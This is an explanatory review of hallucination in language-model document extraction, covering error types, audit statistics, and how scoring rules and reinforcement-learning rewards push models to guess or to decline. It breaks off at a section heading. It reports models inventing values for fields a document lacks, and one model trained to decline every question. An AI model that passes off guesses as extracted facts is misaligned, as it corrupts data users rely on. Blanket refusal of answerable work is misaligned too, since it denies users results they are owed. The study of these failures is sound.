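# Reducing hallucination in document extraction with language models: bounded context, explicit null answers and stepwise decomposition

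## What counts as a hallucination when a model extracts data from a document?

Document extraction is the task of reading a document and returning specified pieces of information in a fixed form. People have long done this by hand, for example by typing an invoice total into an accounting system or copying the number of patients from a trial report into a table. In medicine, extraction is a standard stage of a systematic review, which gathers and combines the research on one question. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a necessary step before reviewers can judge each study's risk of bias or combine the findings.

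Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now extract data from documents in bulk. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues combined fixed rules with language models to turn 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. But a model may return a value that the document does not contain. This is usually called hallucination, but people use the word for several different errors, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

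### From document to record

An extraction system starts with a document and a schema, a machine-readable description of the form it must fill in. The schema names the fields, such as "sample size", and specifies the type of value each takes and which fields the output must include. Engineers usually write it in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExtractBench*, a set of test documents from the software company LlamaIndex, that one schema serves every document of a type, however much the documents differ. Some documents will therefore lack values for some fields, and the system must return null, the JSON marker for "no value", in those fields.

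The model reads the document and the schema as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it, and the software picks one. A search function, by contrast, copies what it finds. A model writes "120" after the field name "number randomised" because "120" is a likely continuation. Usually a sentence in the document makes it likely, but patterns from the model's training can too, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

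Finally, an ordinary program reads the output, checks its format and stores the values. In Schwethelm and colleagues' pipeline, any output that breaks the schema triggers an automatic retry. Engineers can also use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model writes. Both measures only enforce the output's format. A program can confirm that the sample size is a whole number, but that check doesn't show whether the number came from the report.

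### Ten fields from one trial report

In an invented example, a model fills in a ten-field form from a short report of a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. Most of the field names follow the *Data collection form template* (2019) from Cochrane, which sets standards for systematic reviews in medicine. "Allocation concealment" means the method that kept staff from foreseeing which group the next patient would join.

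| Field | In the report | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | parallel-group randomised trial | parallel-group randomised trial | correct value |
| Setting | two outpatient clinics | two outpatient clinics | correct value |
| Number randomised | 120 | 120 | correct value |
| Mean age | 58 years | 58 years | correct value |
| Daily dose | 10 mg | 10 mg | correct value |
| Duration of treatment | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | correct value |
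| Lost to follow-up | 9 | null | omission |
| Start date | (nothing) | null | correct null |
| Allocation concealment | (nothing) | sealed opaque envelopes | fabrication |
| Funding source | (nothing) | the drug's manufacturer | fabrication |

The report states seven of the ten values. The other three fields are absent fields: the document gives no value for them.

When the document states a value, the model can return the correct value, return a wrong value (such as 12 months of treatment where the report has 12 weeks), or make an omission, which is a null or missing answer. When the document does not state a value, a null answer is a correct null and anything else is a fabrication. Studies that start from the returned text rather than from the field also call any value the document does not support a fabrication, such as a dose of 25 mg in this example or an extra drug in a list.

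The same extracted value can be correct under one matching rule and wrong under another. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in a separate benchmark also named *ExtractBench*, give each field its own rule, so an identifier must match exactly but "ABC Corp" can match "ABC Corporation". Zhang and colleagues compare most values strictly, so the text "1,000" does not match the number 1000.

The fabrication rate also depends on the denominator. In the example, the model filled two of the three absent fields, a rate of 67%, but those two fabrications are 25% of the eight values it returned and 20% of all ten fields. It omitted one of the seven stated values. Zhang and colleagues' scoring gives credit for correct nulls, so this output would earn seven points out of ten. A model that returned null for every field would earn three points, with no fabrications and seven omissions. A fabrication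 rate therefore means little without the omission rate.

### Real text in the wrong slot

A misplaced value is real text from the document that the model gives as the answer for the wrong field or item. If the trial report also gives 111 as the number of patients who completed treatment, and the model enters 111 as the number randomised, that is a wrong value. If the model enters the date of ethics approval as the start date, and the report gives no start date, the error counts towards the fabrication rate because the start date is an absent field, even though the date comes from the report. The term "misplaced value" describes where an error came from, so it can apply to either a wrong value or a fabrication.

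*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) gives a clear example. A model had to extract requests from an email that contained only one, using a schema that required at least three. It listed the request, a neighbouring sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". All three entries would pass a check that each one occurs in the email.

Tables in scientific papers can cause the same problem. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), a study of tools that collect bandgaps (an electrical property of semiconductors), has one error class for values swapped between two materials and another for values that appear in the paper but are not bandgaps. It classifies data as hallucinated only when a tool extracts data where there was none. According to Zhang and colleagues, dense forms carry a related risk because they repeat dates, amounts and identifiers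 in the same format, so a plausible value can easily end up in a neighbouring field.

### The document as the only authority

When a model extracts data from a document, an answer the document doesn't support is a hallucination, even if it is true. In general question answering, by contrast, a good answer is a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls consistency with the source "faithfulness" and truth about the world "factuality". *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is a hallucination, though the claim is correct. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) identifies this risk in tasks like extraction, where the source may conflict with what a model learned in training.

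In the funding example, the manufacturer may really have paid for the trial, and a public registry may record it. The answer is still a fabrication, because nobody could have obtained it from the report. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly in testing the extraction of facts about machine-learning datasets from the papers that introduce them. Its answer key marks a field as null when the dataset's paper does not give the fact, even if the dataset's web page does.

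One reasonable objection is that a true value from elsewhere may be more useful than a blank, since a database full of blanks is a poor one. *MatExtractBench* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers materials science papers, keeps values from outside databases as auxiliary information but never counts them as valid extraction labels. This seems the right approach, because readers can tell which values to look up in the paper and which to look up elsewhere. They can't do so when a model fills a gap from memory. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026), a collection of battery test data, gives the example of a model that guesses a battery's chemistry from the name of the dataset. It calls plausible fabrication worse than missing data, because it silently corrupts every later analysis, and forbids its extraction system to fill any field from world knowledge.

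The document can be more than one file. Zhu and colleagues read a dataset's web page first and the accompanying paper second, recording which one supplied each value, while He and colleagues treat a solar-cell paper and its supplement as one body of evidence. It matters that someone decides which files count before extraction starts.

Medical reviewers had already arrived at the same rule for human readers. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) advise that a form should ask "Did the article report that the participants were masked to the intervention?" rather than whether the participants were masked. A report may describe a trial badly, and the form can record only what the report says. They add that when a trial report doesn't mention adverse events, this does not show that none occurred.

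A document that doesn't mention something is different from one that rules it out. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), a study of hospital discharge notes, makes this distinction with a prompt that permits three answers. "Patient denies alcohol use" justifies "no" for active substance use, while a note that never mentions substance use gets "not_documented". The same distinction applies to numbers. If the trial report had stated that no patient was lost to follow-up, the right answer would be 0, and null would be an omission.

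### A null is an answer

Research on chatbots often discusses abstention, which Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define in *Know Your Limits* as the refusal to answer a query. They list several grounds for it: the question may be unanswerable, the model may have too little confidence in its response, or a reply may cause harm. A correct null is different from abstention, although the two can look alike and Zhu and colleagues call the null "correct abstention". Abstention withholds an answer, whereas "not reported" for the trial's start date is a claim that anyone can check by reading the report. If the report does give the date, the null is false and counts as an omission.

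In Cochrane's handbook, Li and colleagues recommend that human reviewers record missing information as "not reported" and uncertain items as "cannot tell", which may prompt the reviewer to write to the trial's authors. Many schemas offer only null, so a reader of the output does not know whether the model searched thoroughly and found nothing or found a passage it could not resolve.

Whether "not reported" is correct also depends on how much of the document the model has seen. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), finding no match justifies a firm negative only if the evidence is complete for the scope it covers and that scope includes the whole scope of the question. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". For example, the official index of all titles at a conference can settle whether any paper there has a certain phrase in its title. The top twenty search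 results cannot, and neither can a complete index of the main track alone, even if all three show the same titles. Similarly, a model that has read only the first two pages of the trial report and found no start date can truthfully return "not in these pages", but it needs the remaining pages to return a null for the whole report.

Omitting the field from the output is worse than either answer, because readers can't tell whether the article didn't report the information or the model missed it. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal powder), describes this ambiguity. In its template, Cochrane tells human reviewers to record missing information explicitly, so that nobody thinks they forgot to extract it. Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark treats a missing field and an explicit null as separate states, whereas Zhang and colleagues' benchmark scores them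 identically.

### Three remedies

Engineers commonly try three ways to reduce these errors. Bounded context means giving the model only part of the document, or a limited amount of text, in each call, in the hope that it will pick up fewer wrong dates and numbers. With an explicit null answer, the form allows "not reported" and the instructions encourage it, because a form that requires a value seems to force the model to invent one when the document has none. Decomposition splits the extraction into several calls, by field, by part of the document or by stage of work, because one narrow task seems easier to get right than ten at once.

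*PhantomFill* (2026) shows the effect of allowing null answers with two versions of a form. One gives every field an escape value, a permitted entry such as "insufficient_evidence" for when there is not enough evidence to answer. The other requires a value in every field, including a representative quotation, and does not allow "no answer". With the second version, the funding field in the trial example could not be filled in correctly.

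All three remedies rest on intuitions about how models behave, which only controlled comparisons using the same documents and model can test. These intuitions can also conflict. A model given only two pages of the trial report has fewer wrong numbers to choose from, but it can't find the sentence about the nine lost patients if that sentence is on page five.

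## How often do models invent values, compared with other errors?

In most audits of real extraction, invented values are a small share of the errors. Models more often miss a value that the document states, or return real text that doesn't answer the question. The percentages are hard to compare because each team divides its count by something different.

### The choice of denominator

The choice of denominator also affects published figures, as it strongly did in the ten-field example. Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, had GPT-4o read 20 papers that used sensors to measure pollution and other exposures. For each sensor, the model filled in 38 attributes, such as manufacturer and battery type, and the prompt told it to return "N/A" for missing information. Two experts extracted the same attributes by hand. A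 hallucination was any value the model gave that the paper did not report.

Each sensor's hallucination rate was its number of invented values divided by 38, the total number of attributes, regardless of how many the paper reported. The median was 2.63%, or one attribute per sensor, and the mean was 3.54%. The papers stated only 289 of the 1,368 possible values (38 for each of 36 sensors), which leaves about 30 absent fields per sensor. Dividing by absent fields instead turns one hallucination into 3.3% and raises the mean to about 4.5%. Dividing by the values the model returned gives a much higher rate. On average, each sensor had about eight stated values and 1.3 invented ones, so roughly one returned value in seven was invented.

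Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues mention the option of dividing by the number of absent fields, but they chose a fixed denominator to keep rates comparable, because that number varies between sensors. However, a sensor with 35 absent attributes gives the model more chances to fabricate values than one with 15, and a rate with a fixed denominator doesn't account for this.

The hallucination count excludes a few values that the model inferred, because the experts accepted them and changed their reference answers to match. Four sensors from a single paper account for 16 of the 39 hallucinations, but their published accuracy is 97%, which is too high for four errors per sensor in 38 attributes. Without those sensors, the mean hallucination rate would be 2.4%. The rate also excludes seven of the 36 sensors, which the model missed completely. At eight stated values each, that would be about 56 omissions,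 although the true number is probably lower because papers often mentioned the missed devices only in passing.

### Hospital records

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma 3, an open medical model from Google, on the records of 38 patients at a New York health system. The typical patient had 279 notes. In 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%), the model returned a value where the answer key, written by one clinician, had none.

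The 1,063 cases include fields that the records stated, so 1.2% is not the rate on absent fields alone. The rate on absent fields would be 2.4% if they made up half of the cases, and 12% if they made up a tenth.

Omissions were far more common. The model's sensitivity, the share of stated values it found, averaged 59.3% across 12 variables, or 79% without the three variables for which it found nothing. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a fabrication may put false information into a database, while an omission loses true information. In the bowel disease study, omissions were also harder to repair. Clinicians could click on each extracted value to see the note it came from, but values the model had missed did not appear on the screen. Even so, clinicians who corrected the model's output matched the answer key on 89% of values, compared with 68% when they read the records without help.

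Neuse and colleagues describe their 1.2% as roughly in line with earlier work by Asgari and colleagues. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, that work tested the writing of clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in 12,999 sentences. The 1.2% and 1.47% are hard to compare directly, because the first is a share of database entries and the second is a share of sentences in generated text.

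### Trial reports for a systematic review

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of errors. The team uploaded 36 studies of sepsis treatment to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model extracted 504 pieces of background information, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 208 pieces of outcome data, such as deaths in each group. Two reviewers compared the answers with data that people had extracted for a Japanese clinical guideline. The team repeated the extraction three times and tried two variations on the prompt.

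Missing or incorrect data made up 91.4% of all errors. The counts below come from the first run with the basic prompt.

| Model | Data | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | background | 46 | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | background | 15 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | background | 13 | 26 | 11 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | outcomes | 62 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | outcomes | 26 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
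| Gemini 1.5 Pro | outcomes | 136 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Fabrications made up 19 of 415 errors (4.6%) and 0.9% of the 2,136 answers. Their share of errors depends heavily on how many other errors a model makes. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single fabrication in the outcome data was under 1% of its errors there, mainly because it omitted 136 of 208 values. Claude 3 Sonnet had the most accurate outcome data, yet fabrications averaged 10.0% of its outcome errors across the three runs, the highest of the three models. A small share can therefore mean that a model rarely invents values or that it omits many.

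Counts of invented values also depend on how a study defines them. Oami and colleagues class data from the wrong patient group, time point or outcome as incorrect. If a model enters a trial's 90-day deaths in the 28-day field, they would count incorrect data rather than a fabrication, even if the trial report gives no 28-day figure.

The results also varied between runs. Fabrications made up 14.4% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's background errors on average, with a confidence interval from 0% to 38.1%.

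### Newer models

Oami and colleagues ran their tests in May and June 2024 and warn that later versions may be more accurate. Several 2026 studies tested models released in 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano produced few. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that fabricated in one answer out of 25 would still produce 75 answers with no fabrications about one time in 20.

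*Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (2026) covers breast cancer pathology reports. On synthetic test reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned values it should not have (false positives) in 21 of 864 cases, or 2.4%, typically where the wording was vague.

Fabrication made up a much larger share of errors in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, which compares five GPT-5 setups for assigning procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. Two of the setups produced 105 and 51 hallucinations, which were 37% and 38% of their errors. The other three produced eight or fewer each, between 2% and 8% of their errors. Slightly more than half of the hallucinations were codes that don't exist. The count also includes real codes that the model misinterpreted, which are closer to wrong values. The share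 may be high because a surgeon's report describes an operation in words and need not contain its code, so a model without access to the list of codes has to supply one from memory.

### What false positives are made of

Han, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, sorted GPT-4's errors by hand on four standard tasks, including finding names in news text and opinions in product reviews. "Unmentioned spans", which are answers that do not occur in the input text, made up 38 of 3,643 errors overall, and between 0% and 4.33% depending on the task. "Unannotated spans", which are pieces of the input text that the model returned but the answer key did not include, were far more common, at 11.65% to 48.46% of errors. Missed items made up another 16% to 53%.

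Han and colleagues say that the large number of unannotated spans raises doubts about the answer keys, because the human annotators may have missed items that the model found.

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, examined a harder case, in which models had to extract the groups responsible, the attack techniques and the software vulnerability identifiers from full-length reports on computer intrusions. Qian ran two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 315 reports, with the more capable GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison. The models found most of the items in the answer key but also returned many that were not in it. On the test reports, GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15.1 vulnerability identifiers per report, whereas the key had at most two.

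Almost none of the extra identifiers were inventions. For all three models, at least 99.7% of the wrongly returned vulnerability identifiers did occur in the report. To find out what the extra answers were, Qian drew a sample of 360 answers of all three types and had two other language models label them. After weighting the sample to represent the whole output, Qian estimated that:

- 65.6% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability that the report discusses but that played no part in the intrusion;
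- 19.9% were relevant to the intrusion but missing from the answer key, which lists only the main items;
- 1.2% had no support in the report.

The weighted shares include 10.0% that were correct answers. Without these, background mentions are nearer to three quarters of the errors, and the unsupported share barely changes. The unsupported share is a lower bound because Qian's software was lenient in deciding whether a report mentioned something. Language models assigned the labels, and no human experts checked them. The two labelling models agreed only moderately well on whether an item was relevant.

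A vulnerability that a report mentions only as background becomes a misplaced value when a model links it to the intrusion. In a database of which group exploited which vulnerability, this error does as much damage as an invented identifier, and searching the report won't expose it. Qian also added a sentence about a fake vulnerability to 45 reports, stating that the vulnerability was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the fake vulnerability to the intrusion in 26.7% of the reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%.

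*CortexCTI* (2026), also on threat reports, reports a similar result. In most of the 155 false positives that gpt-5.4-mini produced when extracting entities, the model had given an entity the wrong type.

Invention was more common in the lists that Barali and Paudel collected from eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the prompt did not ask for a particular number of items, 64.6% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind and 29.8% were inventions. Their matching software was right about only 69% of the entries it labelled as invented, so the 29.8% figure is uncertain, but it is still well above the 1.2% in Qian's audit. The models were fairly small, which may partly explain the difference.

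### Low averages and absent fields

Audits of false positives show what kinds of wrong answers models give, but not how often a model returns a value when it should return nothing. Measuring that requires documents where the right answer is empty. Barali and Paudel tested models on 105 such documents, for example emails that contained no request. When neither the prompt nor the schema set a minimum number of items, 34.9% of the models' answers still listed at least one.

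This is roughly ten times the mean rate in the sensor study and nearly thirty times the rate in the hospital study. The models and tasks differ, but the denominator probably accounts for some of the gap. The rate over all fields equals the rate on absent fields multiplied by the share of fields that are absent. In the sensor study, 79% of the fields were absent, so the two rates are close. In many business documents, most fields are present. In the Zhang and colleagues benchmark, people checked 169 scanned forms field by field, and about 16% of the fields had no marked location on the page, mostly because they were blank. A model that filled a quarter of those fields and made no other mistakes would be wrong on only 4% of all fields and score 96%.

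Zhang and colleagues, whose company sells extraction software, say that the characteristic failure on dense forms is inventing a value for a blank field. Their main score counts an invented value the same as any other wrong value, so two systems with the same score could differ greatly in how often they invent values.

Dividing by the number of absent fields doesn't solve the problem completely, because models are more likely to invent values for some absent fields than for others. In the sensor study, 13 of the 38 attributes, including patent number and warranty time, did not appear in any of the papers. A model is probably less likely to make up a patent number than to assume that a personal air monitor is wearable. Adding more fields like patent number would lower the fabrication rate without improving the model.

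The most informative figures would therefore be, for each field, the number of documents in which it was blank and the number of those blanks the model filled. Researchers may be slow to report these counts. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed 117 publications on automated extraction from clinical studies and found that reporting of results, especially recall, had become worse since researchers began to use large language models.

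## Why does a model guess, and can scoring and training make a null answer pay?

Any value that a model enters for an absent field is a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can raise the score but not lower it, so developers who choose the model with the best score will tend to choose one that guesses.

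Their argument is about factual questions that a model answers from memory. It needs one change for document extraction, because a null can be the right answer there.

### Why a plausible value is always to hand

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none. Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can know it only from having seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

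Any language model can be used to judge statements by accepting those it gives a probability above a set level. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging an even mix of true and false statements. A judge that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from a false one, so a model that writes such birthdays must get many wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, as they tend to after pretraining. Later training can and should move the model away from this match, since a model can always decline to answer.

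A model faces a similar problem when a trial report has no start date. Many other reports have one, so the model is likely to write a date after the words "start date", but nothing in the report favours one date over another. When the report does state the date, the model only has to find and copy it. The theorem therefore helps to explain fabrications, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for fields that the document states.

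Asking a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough. The 2025 preprint of *Why language models hallucinate* describes a test in which an open model was asked for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a candidate answer and a probability *p* that it is right. Under plain accuracy, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Guessing scores *p* on average, so it beats declining whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank scores zero. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of questions those lucky guesses add up.

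If each wrong answer loses *L* points and "I don't know" still scores 0, the guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call *t*. The penalty that sets a given threshold is therefore *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

If the model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. A guess that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.2, so the model should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Giving "I don't know" a credit equal to the threshold *t*, and a wrong answer nothing, creates the same incentive.

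Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests used in well-known leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a reply that doesn't help the user may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply containing factual errors scores 5 or 6.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks first if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a declined question 0. Under that rule, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56.

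### Telling the model how it will be scored

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that examiners use with students. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Under the usual "closed rubric", the model sees the question but not how it will be scored.

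With an open rubric that called for a best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. The share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so the model had been right to decline those questions.

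In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues examined whether scoring encourages developers to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They tested the remedy on SimpleQA with four models from different companies. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the check, then the figure with it. The wrong-answer rates are the difference between two published scores.

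| Model | Correct, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, but accuracy fell for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the check. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where declining has no benefit, the model used its second attempt to pick the better of two answers.

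Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues used the models' default settings and did not design the experiment to compare models. They also concede that closed rubrics are closer to normal use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

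### Scoring a form

Kalai and colleagues studied question answering, so applying their argument to document extraction is an inference. The main difference is that in extraction a null answer gets full marks when the field is absent, so plain accuracy already rewards null answers if the test contains absent fields.

Suppose a trial report mentions March 2019 without making clear what happened then. A model might give a 60% chance that this is the trial's start date, a 30% chance that the report gives no start date, and a 10% chance that the start date is something else. Under plain accuracy, entering March 2019 scores 0.6 on average and null scores 0.3, so the model should enter the date. If the first two chances were swapped, it should return null, even without a special reward for caution.

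Subtracting a point for every wrong entry doesn't change this choice. The date would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and null would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, because null is also wrong if the report gives a date. The penalty has to be heavier for wrong values than for omissions. If only wrong values lose a point, the date scores 0.2 and null scores 0.3, so null becomes the better answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much omissions matter to the person using the data, since a model that avoids wrong values also leaves out real facts.

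The share of absent fields in the test matters just as much. Suppose system A fills in every field and gets 95% of the stated values right, while system B returns null for every absent field but gets only 90% of the stated values right.

- If the test has no absent fields, A scores 95% and B scores 90%.
- If 4% of the fields are absent, A scores 91.2% and B scores 90.4%.
- If 16% are absent, as in the scanned forms that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, A scores 79.8% and B scores 91.6%.

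System B is more accurate than system A only when more than about 5% of the fields are absent. Below that, a developer who chooses by accuracy would pick A, which invents a value for every absent field. If every test document contains all the information the form asks for, a null answer can never score a point.

A test can also contain too many absent fields. In the sensor study by Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues, a system that returned "N/A" for everything would have scored 79%, so stated fields and absent fields need separate scores.

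Kalai and colleagues' threshold fits best where a form has separate entries for "not reported" and "cannot tell", because "cannot tell" means "I don't know", as the escape value in *PhantomFill* does. A test could give 1 point for a correct value or a correct "not reported", and *t* points for "cannot tell". In the March 2019 example, if *t* is 0.75, neither the date (60%) nor "not reported" (30%) reaches the threshold, so the model should choose "cannot tell" and leave the field to a person.

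### Training with three rewards

A scoring rule affects a model only if developers use it to choose or train the model, or if the prompt states it. Developers can train on it directly with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The studies that follow trained fairly small open models to answer questions and did not test document extraction.

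*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

With a two-valued reward, a correct answer gets +1 and anything else gets −1, so in a group with one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, training favors neither. Wei and colleagues gave "I don't know" a reward of 0 instead. The average reward in that group is then −0.5, and "I don't know" becomes more likely because its reward is above the average. In a group with one "I don't know" and one correct answer, the average is +0.5, so "I don't know" becomes less likely. This reward therefore trains the model to decline questions it keeps getting wrong and attempt those it can get right.

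They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, and tested them on four sets of questions. When the models also received documents retrieved for each question, Llama with a prompt but no training answered 37.7% correctly and 54.1% wrongly on average. Training with the two-valued reward raised correct answers to 52.2%, but 47.7% were still wrong and the model almost never declined to answer. With the three-valued reward, 44.4% were correct and 18.8% wrong. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, while its correct answers fell from 38.6% to 37.6%.

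The reward for declining sets how likely an answer must be to be right before attempting it is worthwhile, just as the penalty for a wrong answer does in a test. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show this in *TIAR* for Wei and colleagues' reward, which is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An attempt with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so it beats declining only when *p* is above 50%. If declining earns *r* instead of 0, the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2. A reward of 0.5 therefore sets the threshold at 75%, the same as a penalty of 3 in a test.

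The best reward for "I don't know" depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, and Wei and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. They trained Llama with three different rewards for "I don't know". With −0.5, it answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 26.9% wrongly. With 0, the figures were 56.6% and 19.4%, and with 0.5 they were 50.5% and 15.8%. They preferred the reward of 0 because it gave the highest score when they subtracted the wrong answers from the correct ones. This is unsurprising, since that score uses the same values as the reward. If each wrong answer had lost 3 points, the model trained with 0.5 would have come first, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the model trained with 0.

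Pan and colleagues adapted the reward to each question, making it higher for questions that the model usually gets wrong. Their method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and they trained each model once, so the evidence of an improvement is weak.

### Small changes in the reward

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested a wider range of rewards for declining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical entrance exam questions, each with four options plus "I Don't Know". The table gives the percentage of correct, wrong and "I don't know" answers. The values in the confidence column come from the formula above.

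| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches the formula. A random pick from four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing breaks even, and neither model ever declined. In the last row, Granite declined every question. Before training, it got 46.8% right when it had to answer, so answering everything would score about −0.06 per question, well below the 0.3 for always declining. Qwen got 67.5% right, which scores 0.35, slightly more than declining. A weak model that can't tell which questions it can answer correctly scores best by never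 answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the change from declining no questions to declining all of them is far too large to be chance.

The same team found the opposite problem with open-ended maths questions. Before training, Granite declined only 0.03% of them, so there were hardly any "I don't know" answers to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it still never declined. The team first had to fine-tune it on examples with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". After that step and training with a reward of −0.5, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but correct ones also fell, from 46% to 35%. An extraction model that never returns null would probably have the same difficulty, because reward-based training can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes.

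### Models that stop answering

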